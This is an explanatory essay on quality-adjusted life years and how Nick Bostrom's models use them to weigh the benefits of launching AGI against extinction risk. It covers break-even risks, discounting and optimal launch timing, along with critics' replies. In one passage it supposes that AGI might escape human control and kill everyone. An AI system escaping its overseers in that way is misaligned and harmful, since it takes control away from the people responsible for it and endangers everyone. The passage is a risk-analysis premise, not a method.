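# Quality-adjusted life years before and after transformative AI as a measure of welfare

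## What is a quality-adjusted life year, and why apply it to AGI?

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a unit that combines how long people live with how well they live. One QALY is one year in full health. A year in worse health is multiplied by a quality weight below 1, so ten years at a weight of 0.7 count as 7 QALYs. Health economists devised the unit to compare medical treatments. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied it to the decision of whether and when to launch artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to transform medicine and the economy, if it might also kill everyone.

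QALYs let a health service with a limited budget compare treatments whose benefits are measured in different ways, such as survival rates in one trial and pain-free days in another. *Health outcomes in economic evaluation* (Whitehead and Ali, 2010) describes the QALY as a "common currency" for such choices, and *QALYs* (Weinstein, Torrance and McGuire, 2009) traces it to the need to share out scarce resources between competing programmes. NICE, which advises England's National Health Service on which treatments to fund, now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained. A drug that costs £60,000 more than the existing treatment and adds 2 QALYs costs £30,000 per QALY gained, which falls inside that range.

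### Where the weights come from

The weights come from surveys, and the two methods that researchers favour both make people give something up.

In the time trade-off method, an interviewer describes a health state, such as living with type 2 diabetes, and offers the respondent a choice between ten years in that state and a shorter time in full health. The interviewer then varies the shorter period until the respondent finds the two options equally good. If that happens at eight years, the weight for diabetes is 8 divided by 10, or 0.8, which implies that the respondent values a year with diabetes a fifth less than a year in full health.

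The standard gamble replaces lost years with a risk of death. The respondent chooses between staying in the health state for certain and taking a treatment that restores full health with probability P and otherwise kills immediately. The interviewer varies P until the respondent finds the two options equally good, and that value of P is the state's weight. Someone who would accept at most a 30% risk of death therefore gives the state a weight of 0.7. The reasoning uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. With full health valued at 1 and being dead at 0, the gamble is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so a state the respondent finds equally good must also be worth 0.7.

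According to *Annexe 3* (2020), a review for the UK government, standard gamble scores tend to be higher than time trade-off scores for the same state. The standard gamble has a stronger theoretical basis because it measures what people prefer under risk, but the time trade-off is easier to explain because it involves no probabilities.

Health services rarely ask patients these questions. Instead, patients fill in a short questionnaire, the EQ-5D, about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Researchers have fitted a formula to the public's survey answers, and it converts each patient's replies into a weight. For the newest British formula, described in *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked 1,200 adults to value ten health states each by time trade-off. NICE confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt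 this formula, as Lamb (2026) reported in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*.

Changing the weights can alter decisions even when the treatments stay the same. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) tests the new formula on 39 past funding decisions. The cost per QALY fell by a median of 12% for cancer drugs and rose by a median of 59% for drugs that ease other conditions without lengthening life. The new formula shifted the balance between living longer and living better. That balance is relevant to AGI, which might offer people both.

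### Why dead is 0 and full health is 1

Setting full health at 1 makes one QALY equal to one healthy year. Dead is set at 0 because a dead person has no more years to count. These anchors have less theory behind them than one might expect. In *Drop Dead*, Sampson, Parkin and Devlin (2020) describe how an index of health published in 1970 already included death, as the complete absence of function. Two years later, George Torrance and colleagues kept a scale from dead at 0 to healthy at 1 and tied it to the measurement of preferences. They assigned both values "for convenience" and gave no argument for setting the zero point at dead rather than at, say, the worst possible health. The economist Alan Williams later justified the anchors on the grounds that life expectancy already counts the dead as 0 and the living as 1, and that quality weights extend this by treating some people as more alive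 than others.

Sampson and colleagues want economists to drop "dead" from the surveys. They argue that any two states could anchor the scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water anchor Celsius, because comparing treatments requires only the differences between scores. They accept that dead people should generate no QALYs, but think this is because dead people have no life years, whichever state is set to zero.

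That works when the options give equal lengths of life. When the lengths differ, moving the zero point can reverse the ranking. Suppose one option gives ten years at 0.7 and another gives six years in full health. If dead is 0, the first wins by 7 QALYs to 6. If the zero point is instead a state that used to score 0.5, and full health stays at 1, the old 0.7 becomes 0.4 and the second option wins by 6 to 4.

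Analysts of AGI compare futures that differ in length by centuries, so the position of zero on the quality scale matters a great deal. Without a true zero, the claim that life after AGI would be twice as good as life now is meaningless, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. The top of the scale is another problem, because health economics has no score above full health.

### From yearly risk to years of life

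QALYs are calculated by multiplying years of life by quality weights, and the number of years depends on the mortality hazard, the chance of dying in a given year. If the hazard never changes, life expectancy is 1 divided by the hazard, just as rolling a six, with a one in six chance on each throw, takes six throws on average. A hazard of 2.5% a year gives a life expectancy of 1/0.025, or 40 years.

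Bostrom estimates that people now alive have an average of 40 years left. He subtracts the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounds the result. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, which is roughly 0.05 to 0.08% a year. An annual risk of 0.07% gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

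That number reflects a yearly risk of death rather than a limit on how long a body could last. Today the risk rises steeply with age. In the model it stops rising at about age twenty, though people still die of accidents and similar causes. At a constant risk of 1 in 1,400 a year, about 7% of people would die within the first century and half within about 970 years. Bostrom calls the assumption conservative because advanced AI could also reduce deaths from accidents, infections and suicide. The model assumes that AI would defeat ageing, but he also works through a case in which it does not and people gain only twenty years.

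Expected value combines the years, the weights and the risks into one number. Suppose a patient with heart disease has two years left at a weight of 0.5, which makes 1 QALY. An operation would kill one patient in five and give the others ten years at 0.9, or 9 QALYs each. Its expected value is 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 QALYs, so on this measure the patient should have the operation despite the risk of death.

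The sum assumes that people are neutral about risk. In an example from *Annexe 3*, a 50% chance of living 25 years and a 50% chance of living 1 year count the same as living 13 years for certain. Several studies have found that people are risk-averse about years of life and would prefer the certain option. A patient like the one above might still choose surgery because the gap is so wide, but could decide against it if the gap were smaller.

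### Whose years go into the sum

A doctor advising one patient knows whose years to count, but with a technology that could end humanity, whose years to count is an ethical question. On a person-affecting view, as Bostrom uses the term, only the interests of people who already exist count. An impersonal view also includes the interests of everyone who might come to exist, depending on what people choose now. On the person-affecting view, the loss from human extinction is the remaining life of some eight billion people, about forty years each on average. On the impersonal view, the loss also includes the lives of all the generations that would have followed. Philosophers disagree about which view is right, and the two can imply very different answers about how much risk to run.

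The impersonal view is close to the centre of longtermism, which *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) defines as roughly the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority of our time. In the post *‘Longtermism’*, the philosopher William MacAskill reserves the term "strong longtermism" for the bolder claim that it is *the* key priority. Much of the argument for longtermism rests on the point that, if humanity survives, most of the people who will ever live have not been born yet.

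Cost-benefit analysis adds up the gains and losses from a policy in a single unit, usually money, and recommends the policy if the gains are larger. If the sum includes future generations, their interests can outweigh everything else. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, therefore want to keep the longtermist argument out of government. That argument would require the present generation to make extreme sacrifices for a slightly lower risk of extinction, and a democratic government cannot base its catastrophe policy on it. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, without any appeal to longtermism, already justifies spending much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. Longtermists can thus use it to argue for this spending to voters who do not share their philosophy.

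### Why an analyst of AGI would want this unit

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from age-related and other medical causes. AGI might bring cures for most of what kills them and make daily life far better for everyone. It might also escape human control and kill everyone. Looking only at the chance of extinction or only at the cures leaves out part of what is at stake. Life expectancy would put both on one scale, but it would count a year of pain and poverty the same as a year of health and plenty. QALYs count the healthier year for more. They also measure both the possible loss and the possible gain in life years, so neither has to be priced in money.

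Bostrom compares humanity's position to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, since everyone now alive will die anyway if nothing changes. He thinks this comparison fits better than Russian roulette, which critics of AI development have used, because a player of Russian roulette is healthy and takes a pointless risk. He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, among others, who argue in a 2025 book that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone and that nations should ban work towards it. To simplify the mathematics, Bostrom treats the arrival of AGI as a single launch that either succeeds or kills everyone. He concedes that AGI may instead arrive through a long series of advances and deployments, but expects the main trade-offs to still apply.

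Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* contains the best-known calculation of its kind. The calculation is person-affecting throughout, so its conclusion that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting leaves out everyone who has yet to be born. The omission is striking because Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism. In 2003 he argued that, from an impersonal standpoint, even very long delays to technology could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In a note at the start of the paper's forum version, he explains that he had also planned an impersonal analysis but left it out for length. He adds that judging which timeline would be best all things considered requires taking other important factors into account.

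He also says that the analysis does not by itself support "any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody controls the timing of AGI, and a badly designed pause could cause harm, for instance by pushing the work into secret or military programmes. He still tentatively favours moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to slow down before deploying it widely, which readers may feel is fairly close to a prescription.

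The decision Bostrom models closely resembles a standard gamble, in which a person either keeps their present state or accepts some risk of immediate death for the chance of a much better one. Health economists find out how much risk people will accept and infer the weight from it. Bostrom instead assumes a weight, with life after AGI as good as life now, twice as good, or ten times as good, and calculates how much risk people should accept. Those multiples are not based on the kind of survey that produced the weight for diabetes.

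## How do quality weights turn a chance of survival into welfare?

In Bostrom's simplest model, the only choices are to launch AGI today or never launch it. His later models add the option of waiting until it is safer. The simple model is useful because the later ones build on it and it is easy to see where the quality weights enter.

### The rule, step by step

The first case is never launching AGI. Let m0 be the yearly chance of dying in that case, and q0 the quality weight of a year of life as it is now. Life expectancy is then 1/m0 years, so each person can expect q0/m0 QALYs.

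Launching is a gamble. With probability x, AGI kills everyone immediately and nobody gets any more QALYs. Otherwise the yearly chance of dying falls to m1, the quality weight becomes q1, and each survivor can expect q1/m1 QALYs. The chance of surviving the launch is 1 − x, so the expected value of launching is (1 − x) × q1/m1. Launching is better than never launching if

(1 − x) × q1/m1 > q0/m0

Dividing both sides by q1/m1 gives

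1 − x > (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

and moving the terms around gives Bostrom's rule:

x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

The right-hand side is the break-even risk. It depends only on how many times longer people would live and how many times better each year would be. To calculate it, we divide 1 by the product of those two numbers and subtract the result from 1. If people live 1,400 years instead of 40, they live 35 times as long, and with no change in quality the break-even risk is 1 − 1/35, or 97.1%. If each year is also twice as good, it is 1 − 1/70, or 98.6%.

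Only the ratio between the weights for life today and life after AGI affects the answer, so weights of 0.8 and 1.6 give the same result as weights of 1 and 2. An analyst therefore needs to estimate only how many times better life would become, although that ratio depends on where the scale puts zero. The rule also treats length and quality as interchangeable. Forty years of life 35 times as good as today's would justify the same risk as 1,400 years at today's quality. Both weights have to be positive, because if life after AGI were worse than death, living longer would add to the loss.

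### When the weight matters

One reader of the paper's forum version complained that the figure of 1,400 years looked arbitrary and could just as well have been a million or a billion. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily". He wanted to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when the risk from AI is high, because he had seen some opponents of AI claim or hint otherwise.

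The choice makes little difference in this model as long as people live for several centuries. If quality doesn't change, his formula gives a break-even risk of 80% for a life expectancy of 200 years and 90% for 400 years. Going from 1,400 years to a million raises the break-even risk only from 97.1% to 99.996%.

The quality ratio matters far more when the gain in years is small. Bostrom calculates break-even risks for quality ratios of 1, 2 and 10, first with a life expectancy of 1,400 years after AGI and then with 60, in case AI has little effect on ageing. The table below gives his results and adds two cases calculated from his formula, one with no life extension (the 40-year row) and one in which life after AGI is only half as good as life now (the "half as good" column).

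| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Half as good | Equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | Never worth it | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 60 years | Never worth it | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 years | 94.3% | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

"Never worth it" means that even a perfectly safe launch would reduce people's QALYs. For example, 60 years at half the present quality are worth only 30 years at present quality.

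Suppose someone estimates the probability of catastrophe at 50%. If AGI would extend life to 1,400 years, launching is better than not launching at every quality level in the table, so there is no need to settle how good life would be. If AGI would extend life only to 60 years, launching is worse if life is no better than now, but better if life is twice as good. With no life extension, the only possible benefit is a better life, and launching just breaks even if life is twice as good.

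By this rule, someone who expects a lower chance of catastrophe, 20%, and 1,400 years of life if all goes well should launch unless a year after AGI would be worth less than about 4% of a year now. If that person expected only 60 years of life, they should refuse if quality fell by more than about a sixth.

In the 1,400-year case, doubling the quality of life after AGI changes the decision only for people who think catastrophe almost certain. Doubling quality always halves the minimum chance of survival that justifies launching, here from 2.9% to 1.4%. At a 98% risk of catastrophe, launching is therefore worthwhile if life after AGI is twice as good as now, but not if it is only as good. It is odd that the rule lets a modest improvement in daily life justify accepting almost certain extinction.

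The gain in years could also be small if treatments reached only a few people. If 1% of the population could expect 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, the average would be 53.6 years and the break-even risk would drop to about 25%. If life after AGI were also twice as good for everyone, the break-even risk would rise to about 63%. Ordinary medicine might also improve without AGI, which would make the gain from AGI smaller. If it doubled the remaining life of people now alive to 80 years, the break-even risk in the 1,400-year case would fall from 97.1% to 94.3%, the same as if life after AGI were half as good as life now.

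The quality weight can determine the answer if AGI mainly makes life better, but it hardly matters if AGI also makes people live for many centuries. In Bostrom's simple model, the assumption that ageing would end affects the result much more than the assumption about quality of life, which is one of the model's least important. The result therefore changes little if life after AGI is only slightly better than life now, or even somewhat worse.

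### The patient and the surgeon

Bostrom compares AGI to heart surgery. Without the operation, the patient might live for several more months, with a risk of a fatal heart attack that is small on any one day but grows and adds up. The right choice depends on how the patient feels about risk, how much they care about later years, whether a more skilful surgeon might become available, and how much better life would be after a cure. Each of these factors has a counterpart in the decision about AGI. For example, the more skilful surgeon corresponds to further safety research.

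The rule applies directly to the patient. Someone with six months left who would get 17.5 years from a successful operation would live 35 times as long, so the break-even risk is again 97.1%. Many people would think it reasonable for such a patient to try even a desperate operation, since they would lose only six months if it failed. But the average person alive today would be risking forty years. The rule depends only on the ratio between the two lengths of life, so both gambles have the same break-even risk, and part of the comparison's appeal surely comes from how little the patient has to lose. The comparison therefore suits a frail 85-year-old much better than a healthy teenager.

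Jan Kulveit, commenting on the forum version, objected that the analysis leaves out the patient's own preferences and lets a utilitarian social planner decide on surgery. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that someone can still analyse the trade-offs to inform it. He argued that one can likewise study how AGI would affect various interests without settling who ought to decide.

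That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, since the expected number of life years is the same whoever makes the choice, but a weaker one of the analogy, because people accept risky surgery largely because the patient has agreed to it. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

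### What a 97% break-even risk means

If a hundred worlds like ours each launched AGI at a 96% risk of extinction, on average ninety-six would end up with no people. People in the other four could expect to live 1,400 years, so the average across all hundred worlds would be 56 years per person, up from 40. By the standard of expected life years, launching would be the right choice.

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the catastrophe probability could also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. One reader pointed out that the formula then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% very long lives. The second option yields 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years per person, which narrowly beats 40. Yet the reader expected almost everyone to find it morally reprehensible.

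Bostrom answered that he meant the model to show only that, under its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy up to a 97% risk. He said this does not show that such a risk is "acceptable", and that calling it acceptable could be highly misleading. The model ignores how the gains are distributed, and it values the thousandth year of a life as much as the fortieth. He added that there may be reasons to regard killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected outcomes were the same.

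Bostrom is right that a break-even figure is not a moral verdict, but he presents the figures in a way that encourages readers to treat them as one. He titles the tables of break-even risks "Acceptable AI-risk" and writes in the abstract that even high catastrophe probabilities are "often worth accepting", although the abstract also summarizes the more elaborate models. Häggström similarly objects to the paper's restriction to people who already exist, which he calls a "deniability clause" because Bostrom can tell critics alarmed by the conclusions that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to publish that analysis first and leaving future generations for later.

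### A sum with good and bad survival

Ozzie Gooen had already tried a different calculation in *Critique my Model*. He estimated how many QALYs AGI could be expected to bring to a person who cares only about their own future happiness. He used Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool he created, where users enter a range for each uncertain quantity and get a range as the answer.

The basic method is the same as Bostrom's. In Gooen's simplified example, a person has a 1% chance of seeing AGI arrive and would gain 1,000 QALYs from life extension if it did, so the expected value is 10 QALYs. The full model looks only at futures in which a single AGI becomes dominant, and it has three outcomes for the person:

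- a chance of about 99.7% that they die, in most cases because everyone does
- a chance of about 0.25% that they live on indefinitely in a good way
- a chance of about 0.16% that they live on indefinitely in a bad way.

The rounded figures add up to slightly more than 100%. Death counts as 0 QALYs and a bad life counts as a negative number, which Bostrom's positive weights don't allow. The chance of a good outcome is so small partly because the AGI has to preserve humanity, the person has to live long enough to see it, and whoever controls the AGI has to choose to keep that person alive. The value of surviving depends on how long life lasts, how many QALYs each year contains, and how steeply the person discounts the future. Gooen found it hard to say what the maximum number of QALYs in a year could be.

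The result was an average of 420 QALYs, with a 90% range from about −300 to 1,600. Gooen compares such totals with the roughly 50 QALYs someone might otherwise expect from their life. If the expected value of AGI is higher than that, most of a selfish person's expected welfare comes after AGI arrives, even though they will almost certainly not live to enjoy it.

This is not a case for launching AGI, because Gooen does not compare launching it with a world without AGI. The model therefore leaves out the years that people would lose if AGI killed them. He also concludes that a year of hard work on safety by one person would improve the odds so little that someone purely selfish might do better not to worry about AI risk.

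With Gooen's odds, Bostrom's model would count against launching AGI. A 0.25% chance of 1,400 years is worth only 3.5 years, far less than the 40 that people would have without AGI. Even if those years were ten times as good, they would come to 35 QALYs, which is still less than 40. Gooen gets a much larger total because he allows a good life to last vastly longer. For the average to reach 420 QALYs, a good outcome must be worth at least about 170,000, even after discounting. He first assumed a limit of about six billion years for the universe, and later came across an estimate that useful computation might remain possible for 10^2500 years.

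With lifespans this long, the result depends heavily on the discount rate. After a commenter questioned whether selfish people must value later years less, Gooen allowed a 1% chance that a rational person would use a discount rate of 10^−13 or lower, which is almost no discounting. The average rose from 420 QALYs to 100 million, an increase of more than 200,000 times. By comparison, raising the quality ratio from 2 to 10 would make a good outcome five times as valuable. Gooen called it "kind of alarming how sensitive the result is" to such a minor-looking change, and decided to emphasize the range of results more than the average.

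## How much does the quality weight change the best time to launch?

Developers could delay launching AGI while researchers make it safer. In Bostrom's timing model, a later launch is less likely to kill everyone, but more people die of ordinary causes beforehand, and the survivors wait longer for a better life. The better that life would be, the more people lose by waiting, so a higher quality weight for life after AGI usually makes the best launch date earlier. The size of this shift depends mostly on the discount rate.

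### What people gain and lose by waiting

Bostrom assumes that safety work cuts the probability that a launch ends in catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. If the cut is 10% a year, a risk of 50% becomes 45% after one year, 40.5% after two and about 17% after ten. The risk after t years is p0 × e^(−rt), where p0 is the risk if the launch happened today and r is the continuous rate of decline. A fall of 10% a year corresponds to an r of 0.105.

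The model also allows for a discount rate, ρ. At 3% a year, a year of life a decade from now counts for about 74% of a year now, and a year of life a century from now for about 5%. Bostrom uses the rate only for pure time preference, which means caring less about something merely because it comes later. The mortality hazard already covers the chance of dying before then.

Death and discounting shrink the value of future years in the same way, so the model adds the two rates together. Three quantities then describe the whole problem:

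- A = q0/(m0 + ρ), the discounted QALYs a person can expect if AGI never arrives
- B = m0 + ρ, the yearly rate at which waiting erodes the value of whatever follows the launch
- C = q1/(m1 + ρ), the discounted QALYs a person can expect from the moment of a successful launch.

The expected value of launching after t years is

A(1 − e^(−Bt)) + C × e^(−Bt) × (1 − p0 × e^(−rt))

The part before the plus sign is the ordinary life people live while they wait. The rest is life after AGI, reduced by the delay and by the chance that the launch kills everyone.

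The best date is the point at which waiting a little longer stops paying. Suppose the risk has fallen to p. Waiting brings in ordinary life at a rate of q0 a year, which equals A × B. It also makes the launch safer, which is worth r × p × C a year. Against this, it erodes the expected value of life after AGI by B × (1 − p) × C a year. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

A × B + r × p × C > B × (1 − p) × C

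Solving for p gives the launch-now threshold:

p* = B(C − A)/(C(B + r))

If today's risk is already below p*, the best time to launch is now. Otherwise it is better to wait until the risk has fallen to p*, which takes ln(p0/p*)/r years.

The threshold is easier to interpret when written as a product:

p* = (1 − A/C) × B/(B + r)

The factor 1 − A/C is the break-even risk from the launch-or-never rule, with discounting added. The factor B/(B + r) is less than 1 whenever safety work makes progress, so someone who can wait for a safer launch should demand a lower risk than someone who must choose between now and never. If safety work makes no progress, r is zero and the launch-or-never rule applies again.

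### A risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year

In this example, the probability of catastrophe is 50% today, safety work cuts it by 10% a year, and the discount rate is 3%, Bostrom's medium value. Life expectancy is 40 years before AGI and 1,400 years after it. B is then 0.025 + 0.03, or 0.055, and B/(B + r) is 0.343.

If life after AGI is no better than life now, A is 18.2 and C is 32.6, so the break-even risk is 44%. Multiplying 44% by 0.343 gives a launch-now threshold of 15.1%, and the risk takes 11.3 years to fall that far. Waiting is clearly worth it. An immediate launch would give each person 16.3 discounted QALYs on average, less than the 18.2 from never launching. Launching after 11.3 years would give 23.2.

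The table repeats the calculation for higher quality ratios, and again without discounting. The threshold is also the risk that people would face on the best launch date.

| Quality ratio | Risk at launch, 3% discounting | Best wait, 3% discounting | Risk at launch, no discounting | Best wait, no discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1% | 11.3 years | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
| 2 | 24.7% | 6.7 years | 18.9% | 9.2 years |
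| 10 | 32.4% | 4.1 years | 19.1% | 9.1 years |
| Infinite | 34.3% | 3.6 years | 19.2% | 9.1 years |

With discounting, raising the ratio from 1 to 2 shortens the wait by 4.6 years. Raising it from 2 to 10 shortens the wait by another 2.6 years, and any further increase shortens it by at most about six months more. The best time to launch therefore depends more on whether life after AGI would be better at all than on whether it would be twice or ten times as good.

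Raising the quality weight moves the best launch a few years earlier but makes it much riskier. The best launch has about a one in seven chance of killing everyone at a ratio of 1, and almost a one in three chance at a ratio of 10.

In the model, however, a wrong guess about the ratio often loses few QALYs. Someone who assumes a ratio of 2 and waits 6.7 years loses only 2 or 3% of the achievable QALYs if the true ratio is 1 or 10. Assuming a ratio of 10 when it is really 1 loses more, about 9%. The total changes slowly around the best date because the QALYs gained there by making the launch safer nearly equal those lost by delaying it.

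The quality weight can also determine whether to wait at all. If the risk today is 20%, with the same discounting and safety progress, the best wait is 2.6 years when life after AGI is no better than now. If life after AGI is twice as good, 20% is already below the threshold, so it is best to launch immediately.

### Why the effect levels off

If life after AGI would be so good that the years before it hardly count, waiting one more year reduces the value of that future by about 5.5%, 2.5% because some people die and 3% through discounting. At a risk of 50%, a year of safety work raises the chance of surviving the launch from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of 10%, which outweighs the loss. At a risk of 20%, the chance of survival rises from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of only 2.5%, so launching immediately is better. The gain and the loss are equal at a risk of 34.3%, the last threshold in the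 table.

Making life after AGI better would not move this balance. Both the gain and the loss are percentages of the value of that life, so doubling the value doubles both. The quality ratio matters only because people also benefit from the ordinary year they live while they wait. With 3% discounting, that year is worth about 3% of the value of life after AGI if quality stays the same, and 0.3% if life becomes ten times as good. At that point the year is worth so little that raising the ratio further barely changes the best launch date. Bostrom notes that a ratio of 1,000 or 10,000 would give much the same result as a more modest one. In the worked case, a ratio of 1,000 puts the best launch within two days of the earliest date that any ratio could justify.

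Longer lives after launch shorten the best wait only up to the same limit. The reader who found the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary also thought that a million or a billion years would make an immediate launch best at all but extreme settings. Bostrom replied that this does not happen in his later models, which include discounting and diminishing returns to life years. His conclusion holds in the worked case even without those additions. If nobody ever died after a successful launch, the formula would still give a best wait of 9.1 years. The reader's claim is more accurate when safety progress is slow. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, an endless life would make an immediate launch best at any risk up to 71%.

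### Why the weight matters so little without discounting

The right-hand side of the table shows that the quality ratio barely matters without discounting. Even an infinite ratio brings the launch forward by only about three months. Bostrom observes the same in his undiscounted model, where the centuries after AGI outweigh the few years before it, whatever their quality.

Discounting changes this because it removes most of the value of a very long life. At a 3% discount rate, 1,400 years are worth only 1.8 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times. Doubling quality is then a larger gain than adding 1,360 years.

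When AGI adds little to life expectancy, the quality weight matters even without discounting, as it does for the launch-or-never rule. If AGI extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the best wait before launch in the worked case would be 19.5 years at a quality ratio of 1, 12.9 years at 2 and 9.8 years at 10.

How much the quality weight matters therefore depends on whether it is reasonable to care less about years of one's own life simply because they are further in the future. A discount rate of 3% implies that a person should give up twenty happy years a century from now for one extra year today. Many people do behave as if they cared less about later years, but anyone who finds that irrational, and who expects AGI to bring lives of many centuries, can mostly ignore the quality weight when choosing a launch date.

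### When impatience speeds up a launch

In Bostrom's model, if life after AGI is longer but no better (a quality ratio of 1), the best launch date is later for people who are more impatient. The main benefit of AGI is then extra centuries of life, which an impatient person hardly values compared with the next few decades that a failed launch would take away. In the worked case, the best wait rises from 9.4 years without discounting to 10.4 years at a discount rate of 1.5%, 11.3 at 3% and 12.5 at 5%.

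A better life gives impatient people a reason to hurry, because it would begin on the day of the launch and each year of delay postpones it. Bostrom says that discounting brings the launch forward once the difference in quality is "sufficiently large", but does not say how large that is. His formula gives an exact answer. Writing k for q0/q1, the threshold becomes

p* = (m0 + ρ − k(m1 + ρ))/(m0 + ρ + r)

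A small increase in ρ adds 1 − k times that increase to the top of the fraction and the full increase to the bottom. The fraction therefore rises if 1 − k is greater than p*. Substituting the formula for p* and simplifying removes ρ altogether and leaves

q1/q0 > 1 + (m0 − m1)/r

Above this quality ratio, more discounting makes the best launch time earlier, unless launching now is already best, and below the ratio it makes the best time later. With safety progress of 10% a year, the critical ratio is 1 + 0.0243/0.105, or about 1.23, so more discounting favours an earlier launch if life after AGI is more than about 23% better than life now.

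Bostrom's tables for a quality ratio of 2 fit this. At a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait falls from 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5% to 6.7 years at 3% and 5.7 years at 5%. If safety progress is only 1% a year, the critical ratio rises to 3.4, so a ratio of 2 falls below it, and the best wait lengthens as the discount rate rises. At a starting risk of 80%, it goes from 21.9 years to 27.1 and 31.4 years at the same three discount rates. A ratio of 10 is above the critical ratio even at this slow pace, so discounting at 3% cuts the best wait from 11.7 years to less than three months.

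With a constant discount rate, people who follow the model never have a reason to change their plan. Someone who decides today to wait 6.7 years will find in a year that the risk is 45% and the best remaining wait is 5.7 years. But people often discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future. Bostrom's example is a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the cold water, which would imply a discount rate of around 50% a minute. A society that reasoned this way about AGI could postpone the launch each time the date arrived. Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless postponement, but he is more concerned about it if one company or an international body controlled the decision.

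### How fast safety improves

The speed of safety progress often affects the best date more than the quality weight does. The table gives Bostrom's results for a starting risk of 80% and a discount rate of 3%.

| Yearly fall in risk | Quality ratio 1 | Quality ratio 2 | Quality ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 612 years | 122 years | Launch now |
| 1% | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 2.6 months |
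| 10% | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 8.6 years |
| 50% | 4.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.5 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1.7 years | 1.6 years |

If safety improves quickly, the best wait is short, and the quality weight changes the launch date by only a few months or a year. If safety improves very slowly, the weight can change the best choice from waiting centuries to launching immediately. This is because the threshold is then close to the break-even risk, and a high starting risk may be above or below the threshold depending on how good life after AGI would be.

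The longest waits amount to never launching and should not be taken literally. The model includes only the eight billion people alive today, and at its death rate of 2.5% a year, fewer than 2,000 of them would still be living after 612 years. In reality none would be left, because death rates rise with age.

In the column for a ratio of 10, the longest wait comes when safety improves at an intermediate speed of 10% a year. At slower speeds, waiting adds too little safety to justify the deaths in the meantime. Anyone arguing for a long pause therefore needs to show both that AGI is dangerous now and that safety work would make steady progress during the pause.

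One of the undiscounted waiting times in Bostrom's paper is wrong. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, his first table of delays gives 14.3 years, the same as for a starting risk of 80%. A reader who rebuilt the model got 31.4 years, and the formula in Bostrom's appendix gives the same figure. The error looks like a copying mistake and does not affect his conclusions, because he already says that long waits make sense when the risk is very high and progress is slow.

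### The same ceiling in a model without QALYs

Among earlier work that weighs the danger of launching against the danger of waiting, Bostrom cites a model that Binder published in 2021. It has no quality weights, life years or discounting. Humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction from other causes, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war, and a successful launch ends that risk for good. The goal is to maximize the chance that humanity reaches a successful launch. Delay is worthwhile as long as each year of waiting raises the chance that a launch would succeed by a larger proportion than the background risk reduces the chance of surviving until launch.

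If the risk from AGI falls at rate r and the background hazard is m, this rule gives a launch-now threshold of m/(m + r). This matches Bostrom's B/(B + r) without discounting, which is the upper limit of his threshold as life after AGI becomes infinitely good. The two agree because Binder gives no value to the years before launch, and in Bostrom's model those years become negligible when the quality ratio is very high. For the same reason, never launching can be the best choice in Bostrom's model but not in Binder's, where it guarantees failure.

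The two models give very different dates because Bostrom's m0 is the 2.5% of people who die each year, while Binder's hazard is the annual chance that humanity goes extinct. If that chance is 0.1% and safety work cuts the risk from AGI by 10% a year, the threshold risk for launching is slightly below 1%. Starting from a risk of 50%, the best wait is then almost 38 years, compared with 9.1 years in Bostrom's undiscounted model at a quality ratio of 10. Replacing individual deaths with extinction adds nearly 29 years to the wait. Changing the quality ratio to any value from 1 upwards moves the undiscounted date by at most about three months.

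### What if people live longer without AGI?

The harm from waiting comes largely from people dying before the launch, so anything that kept them alive would make delay less harmful. Bostrom gives the example of learning that treatments would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, without AGI. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does today, and most people now alive could expect to see a much safer launch. A reliable prospect of such treatments would make waiting more attractive even before they existed.

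He tests this in a more detailed model, in which safety work speeds up once AGI exists and researchers can study the real system. The catastrophe probability falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. The quality ratio is 2, and the model includes some aversion to risk over life years. The table shows the best length of pause if AGI is available today, first if death rates stay at present levels and then if medicine immediately lowers them to the level expected after AGI.

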